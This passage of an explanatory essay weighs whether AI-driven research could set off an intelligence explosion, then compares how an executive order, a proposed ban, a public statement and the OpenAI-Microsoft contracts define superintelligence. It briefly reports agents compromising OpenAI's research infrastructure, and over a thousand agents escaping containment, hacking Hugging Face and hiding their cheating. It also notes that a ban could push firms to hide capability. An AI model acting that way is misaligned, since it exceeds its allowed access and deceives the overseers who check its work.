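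Ord also thinks that models of this kind, including one by Eth and Davidson (2025), make a singularity look easier to reach than it is. They assume that every improvement takes effect immediately, but researchers need time to train a new model and put it to use before it can contribute to the next one. If this *generation time* can't fall below some minimum, such as a month, then progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't become infinite by any date, because only a limited number of generations can happen before then.

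This model also falls short of describing superintelligence. Because A measures efficiency, the model describes a growing number of AI researchers who are no cleverer than the first ones, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". They are like the million accountants who could audit a million firms but not write a good novel. Ord considers the model something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

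### Is r above or below 1?

One way to estimate r is to divide the number of times software efficiency has doubled by the number of times cumulative research has doubled over the same period. Both numbers are hard to measure. Genewein and colleagues cite older estimates that algorithms became about 3 times as efficient each year, and a newer one of about 6 times. If, for illustration, cumulative research quadrupled every year (2 doublings), a threefold efficiency gain (1.58 doublings) would give an r of 0.79, and a sixfold gain (2.58 doublings) would give an r of 1.29. The model would then predict a slowdown with the older estimates and an explosion with the newer one.

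The research total is no easier to measure. Someone has to decide whether to count researchers, their salaries or the computing power they use, and how much to deduct for work duplicated by people working at the same time. The historical data also all come from research done by people. r might be different for agents that never tire and can read every past experiment, and it will probably change as the best ideas run out.

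The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam argues that in OpenAI's data AI still automates only short pieces of research, that each gain in AI ability brings a smaller gain in research speed, and that companies need exponentially more money and computing power to keep up the present pace. Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of a runaway acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, weakens that point, although a doubling of speed is not in itself a runaway process. Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change this conclusion.

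Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it costs more than the last, and they concluded from a model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

That finding alone can't settle the question. In the simple model, ideas get harder to find even when r is 1.2, since each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. An explosion still happens because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and the best data on this are private. METR reported no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but the company removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence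 explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out, and that nearly all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

### Not enough chips for the experiments

Agents can produce ideas much faster than a company can test them. If a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a week, it gains little from having 10,000 ideas instead of 1,000, unless the agents can tell which 100 are worth trying. In Cotra's simple model, 100 times as much labour on the same chips makes algorithmic progress only 10 times as fast. If a shortage of experiments limited progress more than the model assumes, the gain would be smaller.

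OpenAI's data suggest that chips are already scarce. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents can't explain the whole increase. That month, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models because of security concerns. Within a week, the computing power used for Astra experiments fell by 59%, and experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

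One reply is that agents can use each chip more efficiently. They can find a bug before it ruins a week-long run, stop a failing experiment early, or rewrite the training code to run faster, as Mythos Preview did on a small scale. The feedback model already includes these gains, since A measures work per unit of computing power. But some ideas can be tested only by training a large model, however well the agents plan.

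Companies can also buy more chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. These developers can therefore increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows for a few years, by taking a larger share of it. After that, their growth will depend on how fast factories can make chips, and automating every task in a research laboratory would not automate those factories.

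### Research judgement

People still decide which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. If these decisions mainly determine the pace of AI research, agents that do everything else may speed it up less than their share of the work suggests. The CRUX experiments support this view, because their agents handled the engineering on their own but accepted weak answers to the research question.

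The first of Anthropic's two replies is that brilliant ideas are rare and most progress is incremental. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Between them, researchers mainly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. So even if Claude never develops good judgement, each researcher could direct far more work than before. This reply is sound within limits. If setting the direction takes 5% of the work and agents do the rest instantly, research could become 20 times as fast, provided experiments could run quickly enough.

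The second reply is that judgement is improving too. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. If the AI judge is reliable, this suggests that newer models have better judgement than older ones. It doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement.

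Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI has suddenly become very good. Much of the progress in both fields comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, and in both a model can practise thousands of times on problems with answers that a computer can check.

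The comparison fits only some of AI research. A computer can quickly check whether a training program runs faster or a small model scores higher, but it can't check as quickly whether the same method will work in a model a thousand times larger or make the model more honest. The method from Anthropic's supervision experiment had the same weakness, despite its high score. A computer-checked proof, by contrast, remains true when somebody uses it on a larger problem.

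Companies may also keep people involved because they want to know what the agents are doing. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if Claude writes code faster than people can read it. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. A company could go faster by skipping such reviews and pauses, so the speed of any intelligence explosion would depend partly on how much risk managers and governments accepted.

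### Would better AI research produce superintelligence?

If the loop works and AI becomes far better than people at AI research, it will be a domain-specific superintelligence. To be superintelligent in general, it will still have to become far better than people at nearly everything else, and rapid self-improvement doesn't guarantee that. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself millions of times. Within days it could beat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had defeated the world's best players, but it had learned only Go.

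An automated research laboratory would have much broader aims than AlphaGo Zero, but it would still need a way to measure success. Reed's objection that models need real-world practice applies here too, because a laboratory that relied on benchmarks might produce models that score ever higher but disappoint their users. The laboratory could instead build a model that learns each job quickly after release, but Reed replies that comparing two ways of learning also requires a varied supply of real problems.

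This argument is more convincing about timing than about the final result. AI companies already have more than a billion users and many business customers, so they already encounter real problems. If Reed is right, the last stage would take years of collecting experience, rather than the months that some forecasts allow. Much depends on whether skill at tasks with checkable answers transfers to other work, and the evidence on that is mixed.

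Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. Matching the experts might not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but a system that did so and was still improving might soon surpass them.

Superintelligence could also arrive without an explosion. Genewein and colleagues discuss recursive improvement as one of four routes to it, along with making human-level systems larger, discovering a new kind of AI, and combining many agents into a collective. Noah Smith doubts, for a similar reason, that the debate matters much in practice. In an introduction to Naam's essay, Smith takes no side on whether an explosion will happen, but expects that, with or without one, AI will soon become strongly superhuman in most or all respects and will "look godlike" by 2040. In November, Smith went further and questioned whether AI safety discussions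 should centre on an explosion.

The speed of AI progress matters even if Smith is right about where it is heading. Ord points out that an explosion would leave less time for safety research and for society to understand and respond to each new system. It could also turn a lead of a few months over a rival into an enormous difference in ability. A government with fourteen years to prepare could pass laws, see how they worked and correct them, but with one year it might not pass any.

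Even if coding agents eventually lead to superintelligence, that wouldn't make today's agents superintelligent. An agent that helped build a superintelligence would have the same abilities as before, and might still make mistakes such as counting the bakery chain's new shops twice. Its successor would be the one that met the definition, but the agent could still be one of the most consequential programs ever written, because its impact would include whatever its successor did.

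## What do laws, contracts and official documents mean by superintelligence?

Under an order, the US executive branch has called all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, since September 2026. Its documents would therefore use that name for both a coding agent and any superintelligence the agent helped to build. In the same month, two members of Congress introduced a bill that uses a similar term, "artificial superintelligence", in a very different sense. The bill would ban artificial superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations.

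### How the US government renamed AI

*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea of renaming AI to July 2025, when President Donald Trump complained that AI was not artificial but "pure genius" and asked for a new name. That December, he tried out "supreme intelligence". On September 22, 2026, he told the United Nations General Assembly that all US documents would replace "artificial" with "super", which he called "much more accurate". A State Department official then instructed American diplomats to change every reference in their documents.

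A week later, on September 29, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) on the White House website. It directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

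The order justifies the new name by the technology's "transformative capabilities" and the "limitless opportunities" it creates. This mixes what AI can do with what might result from it, and sets no level of ability that a system has to reach. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House fact sheet, the old name also implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. Trump's own explanation was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

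For now, SI covers exactly what US law defines as AI. CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces that definition, which covers a machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The spreadsheet bot that forecast the bakery chain's cash fits because the bank gave it an objective and it predicted sales. A program that recommends films fits too. The definition sets no minimum accuracy, so the bot would be SI even if all its forecasts were wrong.

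The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days (until November 28) to propose a legal definition of SI for Congress, including any changes to the existing definition of AI. The White House doesn't appear to have published a proposal by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately. The order changes the name agencies use for the technology, but the law will cover the same systems until Congress acts.

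### Who adopted the new name

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on the day of the order. *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reported that some executives at the event kept using "AI". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was the most enthusiastic adopter of the new term and had begun to call data centres "superintelligence factories". Elon Musk switched to "SI" mid-speech and later said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit from SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had used "superintelligence" as a brand long before the order.

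No leading company seems to have rejected the name publicly. Some company representatives told Lawler that they would use "SI" with the president and the federal government, while others didn't expect it to spread beyond those settings. In a YouGov poll that week, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

"Superintelligence" already had a meaning before it became a new label for AI. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes it as an existing term of art, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that it generally refers to theoretical AI that would surpass even AGI. The new label has some merit, because "artificial" doesn't indicate how powerful the technology is, and the best models now far outperform people at some kinds of mathematics. Names also don't have to be literally accurate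 to be useful. One of Lawler's sources compared the change to Trump's renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but this change is worse because "Gulf of America" was not already the name of a different gulf.

The overlap could cause contract disputes. Suppose a hospital signed a contract in 2025 that requires its software supplier to give notice before using "superintelligence" on patient records but doesn't define the word. In 2025 both sides would have understood it to mean a system that didn't yet exist. If the supplier now installs an invoice bot that it sells to federal agencies as SI, it might have to argue about whether the clause applies. Contract drafters can avoid this problem by defining the word. Wiley warns that federal terms may also diverge from those in state laws, industry standards and companies' compliance programmes.

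### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use superintelligence as a threshold in their plan, so a system's abilities matter a great deal. Their definition changed between the summary they published in early September 2026 and the bill they introduced on September 23.

Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes to ban any AI system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in a broad range of fields, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill's text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

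The summary would have banned much more than its title suggests, because a system that only matches people is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. A general frontier model already matches or beats people at programming, mathematics, physics and diagnosis, and a prosecutor could fairly call that a broad range. Even a spreadsheet assistant that declines all other requests might have been illegal if its vendor built it on a general model, because deleting one instruction could be enough to restore the model's other abilities.

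The bill's wording is stricter, but it is still far easier to meet than Bostrom's definition, which requires a system to *greatly* outperform people in *virtually all* domains. A system that was slightly better than people at 51 tasks out of 100 would qualify under the bill. Whether a system qualifies also depends on which people the court had in mind. The average adult can't write software, read an X-ray or prove a theorem, so a frontier model would probably beat that person at most mental tasks. It would lose to an expert in each field at many of the same tasks.

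The verdict could depend on how the fields are listed. A coding bot that beats experts only at software and spreadsheets does so in two fields on a list of ten. If the prosecution's expert witness divides software into eight fields, the same bot beats experts in nine fields out of 17, which is more than half, and so counts as a banned superintelligence. A sensible judge would find this argument weak, but people who could go to prison over a product need to know in advance whether it is legal.

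Someone also has to decide whether a team of thousands of agents is one system or many. The choice makes little difference under the test of most domains, because copies of one model have the same gaps, so the team probably wins in about as many fields as the model does. Team size matters more for the test of disempowering humanity, since a large team could attack many targets at once. When Sanders announced the plan, he cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. The agents were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The incident was serious, but it fell far short of a plan to disempower humanity.

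The bill also names "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Accounts of their legal effect differ. Casar described a ban on systems that show them, as Roll Call reported, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for regulators. If one characteristic is enough for a ban, the bill could cover ordinary software. A poker program deceives people when it bluffs, and a coding agent might modify its own functions by editing the scaffold it runs in.

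Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strong for deception, given the Hugging Face incident. It is weaker for the main definition, because whether current AI meets it depends on what the AI is compared with. Sanders and Casar might reply that the law is needed if current systems already have dangerous abilities. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI.

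The bill is unlikely to become law soon. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drawn up by the campaign group ControlAI. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law.

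### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence, which sets a much higher threshold. It concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition but clearer about whom the AI must outperform, because "all humans" includes the best expert in each field. The coding bot, the frontier model and the team of agents all fall well short of that threshold.

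The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want to prohibit the development of such systems until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Whether the prohibition covers a system depends on the system's abilities.

The statement's prohibition covers *developing* a superintelligence, but nobody can test a system's abilities until someone has developed it. A regulator enforcing the prohibition would need an earlier warning sign, such as the size of the planned training run or the abilities of the previous model.

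Politicians have also used the statement to support much broader measures. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. Their summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the statement's demand for a prohibition. But data centres also run translation services and spreadsheet bots, so the moratorium would restrict many systems that the statement doesn't cover.

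### OpenAI's definition of AGI and its deal with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Although this is a definition of AGI rather than superintelligence, it is in one way stricter than many definitions of AGI, because the system has to outperform people, not just equal them. Economically valuable work also includes physical jobs such as cleaning, building and nursing, so a system that could only use a computer might not qualify, however clever it was.

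This definition is still mainly a test of capability, since a system could pass before anyone had used it for work. The economy affects which tasks count, because the definition ignores skills that nobody pays for and gives weight to those that earn the most. That makes the list of tasks less arbitrary than one drawn up by programmers, but it also makes the list depend on prices, which AI changes.

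Suppose a system outperforms people at work that accounts for $60 of every $100 spent on labour. It is an AGI by this definition. Competition between AI companies then cuts the price of that work by 90%, so the same amount costs $6, while people still do the other $40 worth. The system now outperforms people at only 6/46, or 13%, of the work by value. It is as capable as before, but it no longer qualifies because it made the work so much cheaper. Karnofsky's long definition of transformative AI avoids this problem by using the list of jobs as it stood in 2016.

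The table applies each definition to three systems. The coding bot is a narrow one, with no general model inside it.

| Definition | Coding bot | General frontier model | Team of thousands of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434: "Super Intelligence" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's summary: matches or exceeds people across a broad range | No | Probably | Probably |
| Sanders and Casar's bill: beats people in most domains or tasks | No, unless software dominates the list | Probably, against an average adult; no, against experts in each field | Much the same as the model |
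| Statement on Superintelligence | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's charter: AGI | No | No; it can't do most physical work and is unreliable at much office work | No, for the same reasons |

Microsoft's early agreements with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology but excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors were entitled to receive.

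The companies replaced these terms in October 2025. Under the new terms, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI, and OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and would include models developed after AGI. In April 2026, the companies changed the terms again. The revenue payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, whatever progress OpenAI makes, so an announcement of AGI would no longer end them.

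A date is a crude substitute for a judgement about intelligence, but nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. Under the older terms, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to deny it. A legal ban on building superintelligence would reverse OpenAI's incentive. A company whose staff could go to prison for breaking the ban would want its models to look unimpressive, and might avoid tests that could show how capable they are.

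### What goes wrong with a proxy

Laws and contracts need terms that a court or an accountant can check, so they often use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that substitutes for one that is hard to measure. The $100 billion test used expected profit as a proxy for capability, but profit also depends on prices, competitors and the number of customers. The oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than $100 billion in 2024, so profits of that size don't require superintelligence. A company that built a superintelligence and gave it away, meanwhile, might never make a profit from it and so would fail the test.

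The Sanders and Casar bill includes a proxy based on computing power. It would immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued rules. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that total in less than twelve days. This measure is useful because a company can calculate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure to identify general-purpose models that might pose systemic risks.

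A compute threshold measures what goes into a system rather than what the system can do. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, developers could reproduce a model that needs 10^25 operations today with about a ninth as many two years from now. The new model would be just as capable but would fall below the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but it would then cover more small systems that pose no threat.

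Using capability as a proxy for harm causes a different error. A law that banned only general superintelligence would miss a system that could break a widely used encryption method or track a government's critics but was poor at nearly everything else. Yet it would ban a superintelligence that only answered mathematics questions in a sealed laboratory. There may be good reasons to ban that too, for instance if nobody could be sure it would stay sealed. But those reasons concern security and control, which scores on cognitive tasks don't measure.

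Impact is just as poor a guide to capability. A firm that dismisses half its accountants after buying a spreadsheet bot may have bought an excellent bot, or it may have decided to accept more mistakes. If a tax on superintelligent systems identified them by jobs lost, it could apply to a mediocre bot and exempt a brilliant one used alongside existing staff.

Some rules can avoid the word "superintelligence". A government worried about unemployment can base its payments on lost jobs and wages, without deciding how intelligent the software is. A government worried about weapons can test whether a model helps people design them, as the bill's list of precursors suggests. That help would be dangerous even from a model that couldn't do spreadsheet work.
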